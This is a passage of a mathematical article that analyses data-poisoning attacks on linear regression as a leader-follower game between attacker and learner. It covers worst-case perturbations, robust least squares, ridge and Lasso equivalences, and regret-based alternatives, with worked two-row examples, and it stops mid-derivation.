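# Linear regression under data poisoning, treated as a Stackelberg game between attacker and learner

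## What is being attacked, and what makes it a leader-follower game?

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a house price or the dose of a drug, from other numbers. The analyst starts with past cases, called training data, each with one or more inputs (also called features) and a known outcome, the response. The analyst looks for weights that bring the weighted sum of the inputs as close as possible to the response, then uses those weights to make predictions for new cases. Because the weights depend on every past case, anyone who can alter those cases can alter the predictions. Data poisoning means altering the training data before the learner fits the model. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied it on data from health care, loan assessment and real estate.

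Much of the theory describes poisoning as a game between a learner, who fits the linear model, and an attacker, who alters data to harm the learner. It is a Stackelberg game if one player commits to a choice and the other sees that choice before responding. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described competition between parties that move in turn. Each player's best choice depends on the order of play, how much the attacker can change, and what the attacker wants.

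### Least squares and ridge regression

Put the inputs of $n$ past cases into a matrix $X$, with one row per case and one column per feature. Put the responses into a vector $y$ and the weights, or coefficients, into a vector $w$. The model's predictions are $Xw$. The residuals are the errors $y - Xw$, and their length $\|y - Xw\|$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Ordinary least squares picks the $w$ that makes this length smallest:

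$$\min_w \; \|y - Xw\|^2 .$$

The gradient of the squared length is $-2X^\top(y - Xw)$. Setting it to zero gives $X^\top X w = X^\top y$, and as long as no column of $X$ is a combination of the others, this has exactly one solution:

$$w_{\text{LS}} = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda > 0$ times the squared length of $w$. The gradient gains a term $2\lambda w$, and the same steps lead to

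$$\min_w \; \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2, \qquad w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Here the inverse exists whatever the columns of $X$ look like. Analysts usually add the penalty to curb overfitting, that is, to stop the model from following the noise in a small sample. Its size is hard to compare across papers, because authors scale the objective differently. Jagielski and colleagues average the squared residuals over the $n$ cases and halve the penalty, so a value of $\lambda$ in their work corresponds to $n\lambda/2$ in the formula above.

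A data set with two rows can be checked by hand. Let the single feature be $x = (3, 4)$ and the responses $y = (1.4, 5.2)$, and let the model be a line through the origin with slope $w$ and no intercept. Then $x^\top x = 9 + 16 = 25$ and $x^\top y = 4.2 + 20.8 = 25$, so least squares gives slope 1. The predictions are 3 and 4, the residuals are $-1.6$ and $1.2$, and the residual vector has length 2. A slope of $w$ gives a squared error of $4 + 25(w-1)^2$. The ridge slope is $25/(25+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 5$, this slope is about 0.83 and its squared error is about 4.69, compared with 4 for least squares.

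### What the attacker can change, and how much

The American standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In data poisoning, the adversary inserts or modifies training samples. In evasion, the adversary modifies the inputs to a model that has already been trained. For example, if the learner above has fitted a slope of 1 and someone whose true input is 3 reports 2, the prediction for that person falls from 3 to 2 and no other prediction changes. Poisoning changes the slope, and therefore the prediction for every later case.

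Attackers also differ in which parts of the training data they can reach. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, distinguish attackers who can change only the responses, only the inputs, or both. An attacker may also add whole rows without changing existing ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, regard this as the realistic case, because changing existing rows would require breaking into the learner's database. That seems right for data scraped from the web, but less convincing for sensor data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that industrial devices come from a few suppliers and share the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who can compromise one device can compromise many with little extra effort. They add that such an attacker may then prefer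 small changes to many readings, because these are harder to detect.

Theorists limit the attacker in two different ways. One is to allow a change to every row but restrict the total size of the change. The attacker replaces $X$ by $X + \Delta$, where the perturbation $\Delta$ must satisfy $\|\Delta\| \le \rho$, and $\rho$ is the budget. The meaning of $\rho$ depends on the norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, limits the perturbation as a whole, so the attacker may spread it over all rows or concentrate it in one. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) sets a separate limit for each column of $\Delta$, which suits features that come from separate noisy measurements. Other work limits each row. With one feature and a limit of 1 on each row, an attacker facing $n$ rows can reach a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{n}$, and is therefore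 much stronger than an attacker limited to a Frobenius norm of 1. In the two-row example, $\Delta$ is a single column, so its Frobenius norm and its column norm both equal its ordinary length.

The responses $y$ can also have their own perturbation. In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) handle this by replacing the loss with its worst value over all permitted changes to $y$. They can then proceed as though only $X$ were uncertain.

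The other way to limit the attacker is to restrict how many rows they can poison, but not how much they can change them. The contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ is the share of training rows that the attacker may replace or add. This idea goes back to Peter Huber's work in the 1960s. In his model, as the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes it, the observed data come from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary contaminating one. Papers also differ in how they calculate the fraction. Lu and colleagues divide the number of added rows by the number of clean rows, so adding 25 rows to 100 gives 0.25. Jagielski and colleagues divide by the total, which gives 0.2, and $\varepsilon$ is defined the same way here. Jagielski and colleagues also remark that earlier studies rarely went above 20%. In practice, experimenters tend to limit the poisoned values too,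 by keeping them within the range of the clean data.

The two-row example shows how differently the two limits constrain the attacker. If the attacker can replace the response 5.2 with any number $t$, so that $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the least-squares slope becomes $(4.2 + 4t)/25$. Setting $t = 61.45$ makes the slope 10, and other values of $t$ can produce any other slope. If the attacker instead perturbs the inputs with $\rho = 1$, the perturbed input vector still has a length of at least 4. The response vector has a length of about 5.39, so the least-squares slope cannot exceed $5.39/4$, or about 1.35.

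An attacker's knowledge is separate from its capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the fitted coefficients. Jagielski and colleagues define a black-box attack as one in which the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect substitute data and estimate the coefficients from it. NIST uses the term more strictly, for an attacker who knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it, and classifies attacks with partial knowledge as gray-box. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study a mixed case, in which the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which NIST makes in order to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

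### Who commits and who responds

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a choice first, and the follower sees it and responds. The leader knows what the follower wants, so it can predict the response to each possible choice. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes its best choice given how the follower will respond, and the follower makes its best response to that choice.

Lu and colleagues set up poisoning with the attacker as leader, and remark that one can as easily reverse the roles. Their attacker adds rows. For an attacker who perturbs inputs, and with $H(w)$ for the harm that the learner suffers from using $w$, the problem reads

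$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \rho} \; H\big(w^\star(\Delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star(\Delta) \in \arg\min_w \|y - (X+\Delta)w\|^2 .$$

This is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem whose constraints include the solution of another optimisation problem. One can approach it by backward induction, first solving the follower's problem for every move the leader could make and then letting the leader choose among the outcomes. The first step is easy for a least-squares follower, because the closed formula above holds with $X + \Delta$ in place of $X$. The second step is hard. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) note in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time.

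The learner can also lead. If the attacker's gain is exactly the learner's loss, so that the game is zero-sum, the two levels share a single objective and the problem becomes a minimax problem:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \rho} \; \|y - (X+\Delta)w\| .$$

The learner chooses $w$ to minimize the largest residual the attacker can cause. Xu and colleagues call this problem robust linear regression, and the estimator that solves it is robust least squares.

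Sometimes the follower has several equally good responses, and the leader's result depends on which one the follower picks. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026), which applies these games to a different problem, describes the two standard conventions. The optimistic convention assumes the follower picks the response that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic convention assumes the follower picks the one that is worst. Brückner and Scheffer use the pessimistic convention for a learner who leads. No convention is needed when a ridge learner follows, because the ridge formula gives one answer for each data set.

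The order of play need not match the order of events. A poisoner acts before the learner fits the model, but the learner can still be the leader because it sees only $X + \Delta$. If it saw $\Delta$ itself, it would subtract it and fit the original data. In the minimax problem, the learner likewise has a matrix but must choose $w$ without knowing which perturbation separates that matrix from the one on which its loss will be measured. Lu and colleagues consider both orders realistic, depending on how aware the learner is of the threat.

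Brückner and Scheffer object to games in which the side that produces the data leads, arguing that no sensible adversary would disclose how future data will differ before the learner commits to a model. The objection is sound for their running example, spam filtering, where the sender rewrites messages after the filter is in place. It is much weaker for poisoning, because the attacker's move necessarily reaches the learner as training data.

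In a third version of the game, the players choose at the same time. The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. In regression, this is a pair of $w$ and $\Delta$ in which each is the best response to the other. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, list what must hold for such a pair to be a sensible recommendation: both players move simultaneously, know each other's costs and options, act rationally, and face a game with exactly one equilibrium. If there are two equilibria and each player aims at a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Uniqueness is hard to prove. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof that Brückner and Scheffer had published in 2009, and the three had to derive new conditions.

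The argument for simultaneous play is that the follower often lacks full information. Brückner and colleagues note that email providers and credit card companies do not publish complete descriptions of their security measures, and for that reason they regard the Stackelberg assumption as usually pessimistic. But an adversary can learn a good deal about a model in use by probing it, and the Nash solution then carries no guarantee.

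### What the attacker is trying to achieve

The harm $H$ has so far been left open, and the literature fills it in with three different payoffs.

The attacker may want a large residual on the perturbed data, $\|y - (X+\Delta)w\|$. This residual is the payoff in the minimax problem, which makes the game zero-sum.

The attacker may instead want a large clean error, which is the fitted model's squared error on unpoisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues give their attacker this payoff and measure it on a separate, unpoisoned data set. The learner still minimises the error on the poisoned training data, so the two players optimise different quantities and the bilevel problem no longer reduces to a minimax problem.

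Two perturbations of the example, both of length 1, show how much this choice matters. In each case, the learner refits by least squares after the change, and the original two rows are the clean data.

| Perturbation Δ | Slope after refitting | Residual length on perturbed data | Clean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.885 | 2.94 | 4.33 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.25 | 2 | 5.56 |

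With $\Delta = (0.8, -0.6)$, the training data fit the line visibly worse, but the clean error hardly rises. With $\Delta = (-0.6, -0.8)$, every input shrinks by a fifth. The learner compensates with a steeper slope, and the residual is exactly as long as before. The quality of the fit therefore doesn't reveal the attack, even though the clean error rises by 39%. Lu and colleagues raise this concern about attacks that use the zero-sum payoff as a shortcut, since the loss on the training data need not reflect the damage on test data.

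The last payoff is a chosen prediction. Here the opponent does not care whether the model is accurate, and "data provider" is a better name than attacker. A loan applicant wants a low estimate of risk whatever the truth may be. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) treats the least-squares version of this game, with the learner as leader. For each input vector $x_i$ the provider has a desired prediction $z_i$, and moves $x_i$ to an altered version $\hat{x}_i$ that brings the prediction towards $z_i$ without straying far from $x_i$. One can write this as

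$$\min_{\hat{x}_i} \; (w^\top \hat{x}_i - z_i)^2 + \gamma \|\hat{x}_i - x_i\|^2 ,$$

where $\gamma > 0$ sets the cost of moving. With slope 1, a true input of 3, a desired prediction of 6 and $\gamma = 1$, the provider reports 4.5, halfway between the two. No fixed budget appears here, because the cost of moving does the work of $\rho$.

Brückner and Scheffer introduced the framework. They observe that a fraudster's profit is not simply the reverse of an email provider's accuracy, and that a learner who plays minimax against such an opponent may be too pessimistic. In their model the attacker acts after the learner has published $w$, so the timing is that of an evasion attack. The model belongs alongside poisoning because the learner anticipates the altered inputs when fitting and chooses the $w$ that predicts best on them. Poisoning attacks can also target specific predictions. Jagielski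 and colleagues call these integrity attacks, as opposed to availability attacks, which degrade predictions overall.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Both ways of limiting the attacker have produced a literature on "robust" regression, but the word means something different in each. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference to timing. In distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for data unlike its training data, the mismatch arises after the learner has decided, so the learner hedges against the worst case by solving a min-max problem. In classical robust statistics, the data are contaminated before the decision. The learner knows that some of the data are bad and tries to undo the damage by finding the parameters and the repaired data set that fit each other best, which is a min-min problem.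 Blanchet and colleagues call the first kind of estimator pessimistic and the second optimistic. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds that an adversary who contaminates the data in advance has no access to the specific model that the learner will select.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver draw a similar contrast within linear regression. The goal in the minimax problem above is to find the $w$ that does best against the most harmful $\Delta$. An older method, total least squares, instead treats $\Delta$ as a correction, with $X + \Delta$ as the matrix the analyst should have had, and chooses $w$ and $\Delta$ together to make both the residual and the correction small. They also note that robust optimisation generally keeps the loss and adds a penalty, while robust statistics replaces the loss itself, for instance by summing absolute residuals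 instead of squared ones.

Here, "robust" means protected against a bounded perturbation, as in robust least squares, and "outlier-resistant" describes an estimator that can tolerate a few arbitrarily bad rows. The standard example of an outlier-resistant estimator is trimmed least squares, which leaves out the rows with the largest residuals. An estimator with one kind of protection may not have the other.

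## What should a learner choose who must commit before a bounded perturbation?

With the Frobenius norm as the measure of the perturbation, the minimax problem for a learner who leads is

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \rho} \; \|(X+\Delta)w - y\| .$$

The inner maximum has a short formula, even though the attacker can change every entry of $X$ and maximising a length over a ball is a non-convex problem, the kind that can have many local maxima.

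### The most damaging perturbation

Fix $w$ and write $r = y - Xw$ for the residual vector on the unperturbed data. After the perturbation the residual vector is $r - \Delta w$. The triangle inequality limits its length, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to each row of $\Delta$, limits the length of $\Delta w$:

$$\|r - \Delta w\| \;\le\; \|r\| + \|\Delta w\| \;\le\; \|r\| + \|\Delta\|_F \|w\| \;\le\; \|r\| + \rho\|w\| .$$

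So no perturbation within the budget can push the residual above $\|r\| + \rho\|w\|$. One perturbation reaches that ceiling:

$$\Delta^\star = -\rho \, \frac{r\, w^\top}{\|r\|\,\|w\|} .$$

Its Frobenius norm is exactly $\rho$. Multiplying it by $w$ gives $-\rho\|w\|\, r/\|r\|$, a vector that points directly against $r$, and subtracting that vector from $r$ lengthens $r$ by $\rho\|w\|$ without turning it. (If $r$ is zero, any unit vector can take the place of $r/\|r\|$. If $w$ is zero, the inputs play no part in the predictions and no perturbation matters.)

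Every row of $\Delta^\star$ is a multiple of $w$, so the matrix has rank one. The entry for case $i$ and feature $j$ is proportional to $r_i w_j$. The attacker therefore makes the largest changes to the cases that the model already fits badly, and within those cases to the features with the largest coefficients.

The minimax problem has now become an ordinary minimisation:

$$\min_w \; \|y - Xw\| + \rho\|w\| .$$

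*Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997) derives the same expression with a budget on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so the attacker has more perturbations to choose from, but it gains nothing because the best perturbation has rank one and the two norms are equal for rank-one matrices.

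In the two-row example, with inputs $(3, 4)$ and responses $(1.4, 5.2)$, let the budget be $\rho = 3$. For a positive slope $w$ the worst residual is

$$\sqrt{4 + 25(w-1)^2} + 3w .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $25(1-w) = 3\sqrt{4 + 25(w-1)^2}$, which holds at $w = 0.7$. The residual on the unperturbed data is then 2.5, and the worst residual is $2.5 + 2.1 = 4.6$, compared with $2 + 3 = 5$ for the least-squares slope of 1.

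A direct calculation confirms the 4.6. At slope 0.7 the residuals are $-0.7$ and $2.4$, so $\Delta^\star = (0.84, -2.88)$ and the inputs become $3.84$ and $1.12$. The predictions are then about 2.69 and 0.78, and the new residual vector is about $(-1.29, 4.42)$, which has length 4.6.

As the budget grows, the slope falls, and from $\rho \approx 4.64$ it is zero. In general the robust solution is $w = 0$ once

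$$\rho \;\ge\; \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|} ,$$

which here is $25/5.39$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain the threshold geometrically for a single feature. The attacker can move the input vector anywhere within a circle of radius $\rho$, and at the threshold the circle just reaches a vector perpendicular to $y$. Such an input carries no information about the response, so a learner who has to allow for it does best to ignore the feature. The original input vector has length 5, which means that the learner gives up before the attacker is able to erase the inputs altogether.

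### When the responses can change too

Suppose the attacker can also add a vector $\delta$, with its own budget $\rho_y$, to the responses. The same argument then adds $\rho_y$ to the worst residual. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out, this constant does not affect which $w$ is best.

A shared budget does have an effect. Put $\Delta$ and $\delta$ side by side in one matrix and let its Frobenius norm be at most $\rho$. The perturbed residual is $r$ minus this matrix times the vector $(w, -1)$, whose length is $\sqrt{\|w\|^2+1}$. The earlier steps then give

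$$\min_w \; \|y - Xw\| + \rho\sqrt{\|w\|^2 + 1} .$$

With $\rho = 3$, the slope in the example is about 0.83, and the worst residual is 6.07, compared with 6.24 for least squares. The learner shrinks the slope less than before, even though the attacker is stronger. The attacker can now do harm through the responses even when the slope is zero, so shrinking gives less protection. The new penalty is also flat near $w = 0$, so no finite budget drives the slope to zero.

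In *On robust solutions to linear least squares problems affected by data uncertainty*, Pınar and Arıkan (2004) consider a joint budget of this kind appropriate when errors in different entries are related and only their combined size is known. With such a budget, the choice of units matters, because recording a house price in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes how much of the budget a given alteration uses.

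### Computing the estimator

The objective $\|y - Xw\| + \rho\|w\|$ is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. It also fits a standard form. *Robust approximation*, a section of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook on convex optimisation, rewrites it as

$$\min_{w,\,t_1,\,t_2} \; t_1 + \rho\, t_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|y - Xw\| \le t_1, \quad \|w\| \le t_2 .$$

This is a second-order cone programme, which has a linear objective and constraints that limit the lengths of vectors depending linearly on the unknowns. General-purpose solvers handle such problems efficiently. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) used this approach and reported that it takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of the data matrix, a factorisation into two rotations and a list of stretching factors.

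Chandrasekaran and colleagues, working independently in the same year, used the decomposition itself. Where neither $w$ nor the residual is zero, setting the gradient to zero gives

$$w = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top y, \qquad \alpha = \rho\,\frac{\|y - Xw\|}{\|w\|} .$$

The first equation is the ridge formula, so the robust solution is a ridge fit with a particular penalty, $\alpha$. But $\alpha$ and $w$ depend on each other. Substituting the first equation into the second leaves one equation in $\alpha$ alone, called a secular equation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that it has at most one positive root. Once the decomposition of $X$ is available, testing a candidate $\alpha$ takes only a few operations per feature, and bisection finds the root. In the example, $\alpha = 3 \times 2.5/0.7 \approx 10.7$, and $25/(25 + 10.7)$ recovers the slope of 0.7.

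The equations fail when the budget exceeds the threshold and the solution is zero, and also when the model fits the observed data perfectly. If the responses in the example had been 3 and 4, a slope of 1 would leave no residual, and the worst residual for a slope $w$ would be $5|w-1| + \rho|w|$. The best slope would then be 1 for every budget $\rho$ below 5 and 0 for every budget above 5. At $\rho = 5$, every slope between 0 and 1 would be equally good.

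The derivation adapts easily to an attacker who can change only some of the features. For example, a lender may worry about the income that applicants report but trust the repayment history in its own records. The perturbation is then zero in the trusted columns, and the penalty applies only to the coefficients of the other features.

Perturbations with a fixed internal pattern are harder to handle. When a model predicts from the last few readings of a sensor, each reading appears in several rows, so an attacker who alters one reading changes all of those entries together. The simple formula assumes the entries can change independently, so it overstates what the attacker can do. El Ghaoui and Lebret solve the patterned problem exactly by semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. This still runs in polynomial time but takes considerably more computation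 than the simple formula.

### Why the formula applies to poisoned data

The derivation starts from $X$ and perturbs it, whereas the victim of poisoning has only $X_{\text{obs}} = X + \Delta$. The formula survives because a ball is symmetric. If the observed matrix lies within $\rho$ of the clean one, then the clean one lies within $\rho$ of the observed one. Applying the bound around $X_{\text{obs}}$ gives, for every $w$,

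$$\|y - Xw\| \;\le\; \|y - X_{\text{obs}}w\| + \rho\|w\| .$$

The learner knows every term on the right-hand side. Minimising that side gives the fit with the best guarantee on the clean training rows, even though the learner never recovers those rows. The guarantee requires $\rho$ to be at least as large as the attack.

A guarantee is only an upper limit, so the fit with the lowest limit need not have the lowest clean error. The example illustrates this difference with $\rho = 1$ and two attacks that each use the whole budget, one shrinking both inputs by a fifth and the other stretching both by a fifth. The learner fits the altered data, and the clean error is that fit's error on the original two rows.

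| Attack | Least-squares slope | Clean squared error | Robust slope | Clean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 4.17 |
| inputs shrunk by a fifth | 1.25 | 5.56 | 1.12 | 4.37 |
| inputs stretched by a fifth | 0.83 | 4.69 | 0.78 | 5.24 |

When the attacker shrinks the inputs, least squares overestimates the slope and the robust penalty removes most of the excess. When the attacker stretches them, least squares underestimates the slope and the penalty lowers it further, so the robust learner does worse than the ordinary one. The guarantee holds in both cases but is loose, with upper limits on the robust learner's clean squared error of about 10.2 and 7.9. Robust least squares still has the smaller maximum over these two attacks, 5.24 against 5.56, but that is little evidence about the many other attacks available for the same budget.

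The mismatch comes from the attacker's payoff. The formula assumes an attacker who wants a large residual on the matrix used to measure the loss, and smaller coefficients always help against that attacker. A poisoner who wants a large clean error can benefit from coefficients that are too small or too large. The guarantee covers the clean versions of the training rows, so it extends to later predictions only as far as the new data resemble those rows.

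### Limits on each feature, and the Lasso

The penalty $\rho\|w\|$ is a consequence of the Frobenius norm. Other limits on the attacker lead to other penalties. Xu and colleagues give each feature its own budget, so that column $j$ of the perturbation, $\Delta_j$, has length at most $c_j$. Since $\Delta w$ is the sum of the columns weighted by the coefficients, the triangle inequality now gives a worst residual of

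$$\|y - Xw\| + \sum_j c_j |w_j| .$$

The attacker attains it by giving every column of the perturbation its full length along the residual, $\Delta_j = -c_j\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\, r/\|r\|$, so that all the columns push the residual in the same direction.

With equal budgets, and features scaled to a common length, this is the Lasso, a widely used method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The usual Lasso squares the residual length, but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent after the penalty is resized. The two-row example has only one feature, so the column budget and the Frobenius budget are the same and the slope is again 0.7.

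Analysts mostly use the Lasso because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the game gives a reason to do so. At the solution, coefficient $j$ must be zero if $|X_j^\top r| < c_j\|r\|$, where $X_j$ is the feature's column, $r$ is the residual, and $c_j$ is the attacker's budget for that column. Dividing the left side by $\|r\|$ gives the distance the attacker must move the column to make it perpendicular to the residual, at which point the feature can no longer improve the fit. Xu and colleagues say that a feature keeps a nonzero coefficient if it is relevant under every allowed perturbation. Under a Frobenius budget, there is no such test for individual features, and all the coefficients reach zero together.

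The two penalties also differ in strength. With coefficients 0.6 and 0.8, a Frobenius budget of 1 adds 1 to the residual, while a separate budget of 1 for each column adds a total of 1.4, since the attacker does not have to divide one budget between two features.

Xu and colleagues extend the result to limits that link the columns. If the sum of the perturbation's column lengths is limited, the attacker should perturb only the feature with the largest coefficient, and the penalty becomes that limit times the largest $|w_j|$. This gives the learner reason to spread weight across features. If the attacker can corrupt at most $k$ features and the learner doesn't know which, the penalty includes only the $k$ largest terms $c_j|w_j|$. But limits on each row do not produce a simple penalty added to the residual length.

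The analyst first describes what the attacker can do and derives the penalty from that description, rather than following the usual practice of picking a penalty and checking whether it predicts well. Describing the attacker is the hard part. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing each $c_j$ so that the disturbance exceeds it only with a stated small probability. This makes sense for measurement noise with a known mean and variance, but an attacker's changes have no such distribution. The analyst has to set the attacker's budget some other way, such as by the size of change that an audit of the records would catch.

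### Are worst-case fits too cautious?

In *A Novel Robust Approach to Least Squares Problems with Bounded Data Uncertainties*, Kalantarova, Donmez and Kozat (2012) say that robust least squares usually gives unsatisfactory results on average because it tunes the fit to the worst possible matrix. In *Structured Least Squares Problems and Robust Estimators*, Pilanci, Arikan and Pinar (2010) agree and add that its performance varies a good deal with the assumed budget, which the analyst may not know.

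The example supports both complaints, at least for large budgets:

| Budget ρ | Robust slope | Worst residual, robust | Worst residual, least squares | Squared error of the robust fit if nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.96 | 3 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.83 | 4 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 4.60 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 5.20 | 6 | 11.11 |
| 4.64 | 0 | 5.39 | 6.64 | 29 |

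At $\rho = 3$, the learner reduces the worst residual by 8% but increases the squared error without an attack by 56%. Between $\rho = 4$ and $\rho = 4.64$, the slope falls from nearly 0.5 to zero, so a modest misjudgement of the budget can leave the learner with a model that ignores its input. At $\rho = 1$, both the increase in squared error and the reduction in the worst residual are very small.

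A larger test in *Robust approximation* is more favourable to the robust fit. It has 50 rows, 20 coefficients and a data matrix that can vary by roughly 10% in two fixed directions. Over 100,000 random perturbations, the least-squares residual ranged from about 0.5 to 4.9, while the robust residual stayed between 2.0 and 2.6. The robust fit avoided the largest residuals of least squares but never came close to the smallest.

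Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, argue that worst-case solutions need not be overly conservative if the analyst chooses the set of perturbations well. Their evidence is a portfolio of ten assets, an example that involves neither regression nor an attacker. Two of three robust formulations came close to an exact probabilistic model, and after random changes of up to 2% to the returns, at least one robust formulation always beat the exact model. The third was noticeably too cautious on the original data, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of set.

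One reply to the complaint keeps the worst case but changes what the learner is trying to avoid. Regret is the gap between the learner's squared residual and the smallest one that anybody could have achieved on the same perturbed data:

$$R(w, \Delta) = \|y - (X+\Delta)w\|^2 - \min_v \|y - (X+\Delta)v\|^2 .$$

The learner picks the $w$ whose largest regret is smallest. Perturbations that would ruin every fit no longer dominate the choice, because the learner could not have done much better under them. *Linear Minimax Regret Estimation with Bounded Data Uncertainties* (Eldar, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2003) had earlier applied the idea to the error in the estimated coefficients, comparing a linear estimator with one that knows the true coefficients. Kalantarova and colleagues use residuals because the true coefficients are unknown, as does the later *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded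 Data Uncertainties* (Vanli, Donmez and Kozat, 2013). The subtracted minimum makes the problem difficult, so the two residual-based papers replace it with a first-order approximation and solve the resulting problem by semidefinite programming. The approximation is accurate for small perturbations, and both papers report that it also works well in simulations with fairly large ones.

The two-row example is small enough to solve without the first-order approximation. With $\rho = 3$, the slope with the smallest maximum regret is exactly 1, the least-squares slope. At that slope the regret is largest under two perturbations, one that shortens the inputs so much that the best slope in hindsight would have been 2.55, and one that lengthens them so much that it would have been 0.58. The regret is 10.4 in both cases. The robust slope of 0.7 does better against the long inputs, but its regret reaches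 14.9 when the inputs are short. (The first-order approximation also selects a slope of 1, though it puts the regret at 9.) Minimizing the maximum regret therefore undoes all of the robust slope's shrinkage here, and the worst residual goes back up from 4.6 to 5. Vanli and colleagues describe their method as a compromise between robust and ordinary least squares, but it is not a compromise when there is a single feature and the budget is smaller than the length of the input vector.

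Pilanci and colleagues go further and minimise the best-case residual, assuming that the perturbation is the one that makes the data fit best. With $\rho = 1$ this raises the slope in the example to 1.08, whereas the worst-case rule lowers it to 0.92. They report smaller average errors than competing methods in signal-processing problems, where the disturbance is noise. The assumption is reasonable for noise but a poor choice against an attacker who knows the learner is making it. If the attacker shrinks the inputs by a fifth, as above, the best-case learner raises the slope, already too steep at 1.25, to 1.38, which increases the clean squared error from 5.56 to 7.59.

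The complaint about average performance has the same limitation. Average performance is defined only when the perturbations follow a distribution, as they do with a noisy instrument but not with an attacker.

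## Is ridge regression already the robust estimator?

If the budget limits the Frobenius norm of the whole perturbation, robust least squares and ridge regression produce the same set of fits. As the secular equation showed, the robust solution is a ridge fit with penalty

$$\lambda = \rho\,\frac{\|y - Xw\|}{\|w\|},$$

provided that neither $w$ nor the residual is zero. The converse also holds. Take any ridge fit $w$ with penalty $\lambda$ and set $\rho = \lambda\|w\|/\|y - Xw\|$. Then $w$ satisfies the optimality condition of the robust problem with that budget, and because the robust objective is convex, $w$ solves the problem.

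In the two-row example, the budget of 3 that gave a slope of 0.7 corresponds to a penalty of about 10.71. Conversely, the ridge fit with $\lambda = 5$ has a slope of 0.83 and a residual of length 2.17, so it is the robust fit for a budget of 1.92. The same calculation gives the attack budget that any ridge fit guards against.

The two methods differ only in how the learner sets $\lambda$. Ridge users mostly rely on cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data, measures the error on the rest, and keeps the $\lambda$ with the lowest error. This estimates the error on more data of the same kind, and the attacker's budget plays no part in it. Nobody would seriously cross-validate on two rows, but the sum is easy: fitting each row in turn and predicting the other gives the lowest error at $\lambda = 0$, which offers no protection at all. (Poisoned data cause further trouble for cross-validation,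 which the experiments discussed later bring out.)

A robust learner starts from the budget $\rho$, and the data then determine the penalty $\lambda$. In the example, budgets of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to penalties of about 2.2, 5.3, 10.7 and 28.6. The penalty grows faster than the budget because a larger budget lengthens the residual and shrinks $w$.

### A limit on each row

Suppose the attacker may instead move the inputs of each row by a distance of at most $\delta$. If row $i$ has residual $r_i$ and its inputs change by $d_i$, the new residual is at most $|r_i| + \delta\|w\|$ in size, and the change $d_i = -\delta\,\mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,w/\|w\|$ attains that maximum. The rows do not compete for a shared budget, so the attacker uses the full distance on every one of them. The learner's problem becomes

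$$\min_w \; \sum_{i=1}^n \big(|r_i| + \delta\|w\|\big)^2 .$$

The same formula describes adversarial training, a defence against evasion in which the learner fits the model to inputs altered in the worst possible way. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that it has the same solution as robust regression with a limit on each row. The training rows stand in for the future inputs that an evasion attacker would alter. As with poisoning, the learner commits to $w$ without knowing the change, so the minimisation is the same. A limit on each row is easier to justify for evasion, where every input may come from a different person, than for a single poisoner with limited total effort.

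Moving all $n$ rows by $\delta$ takes a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$, so the natural comparison is with a total budget of that size. Squaring the worst residual gives

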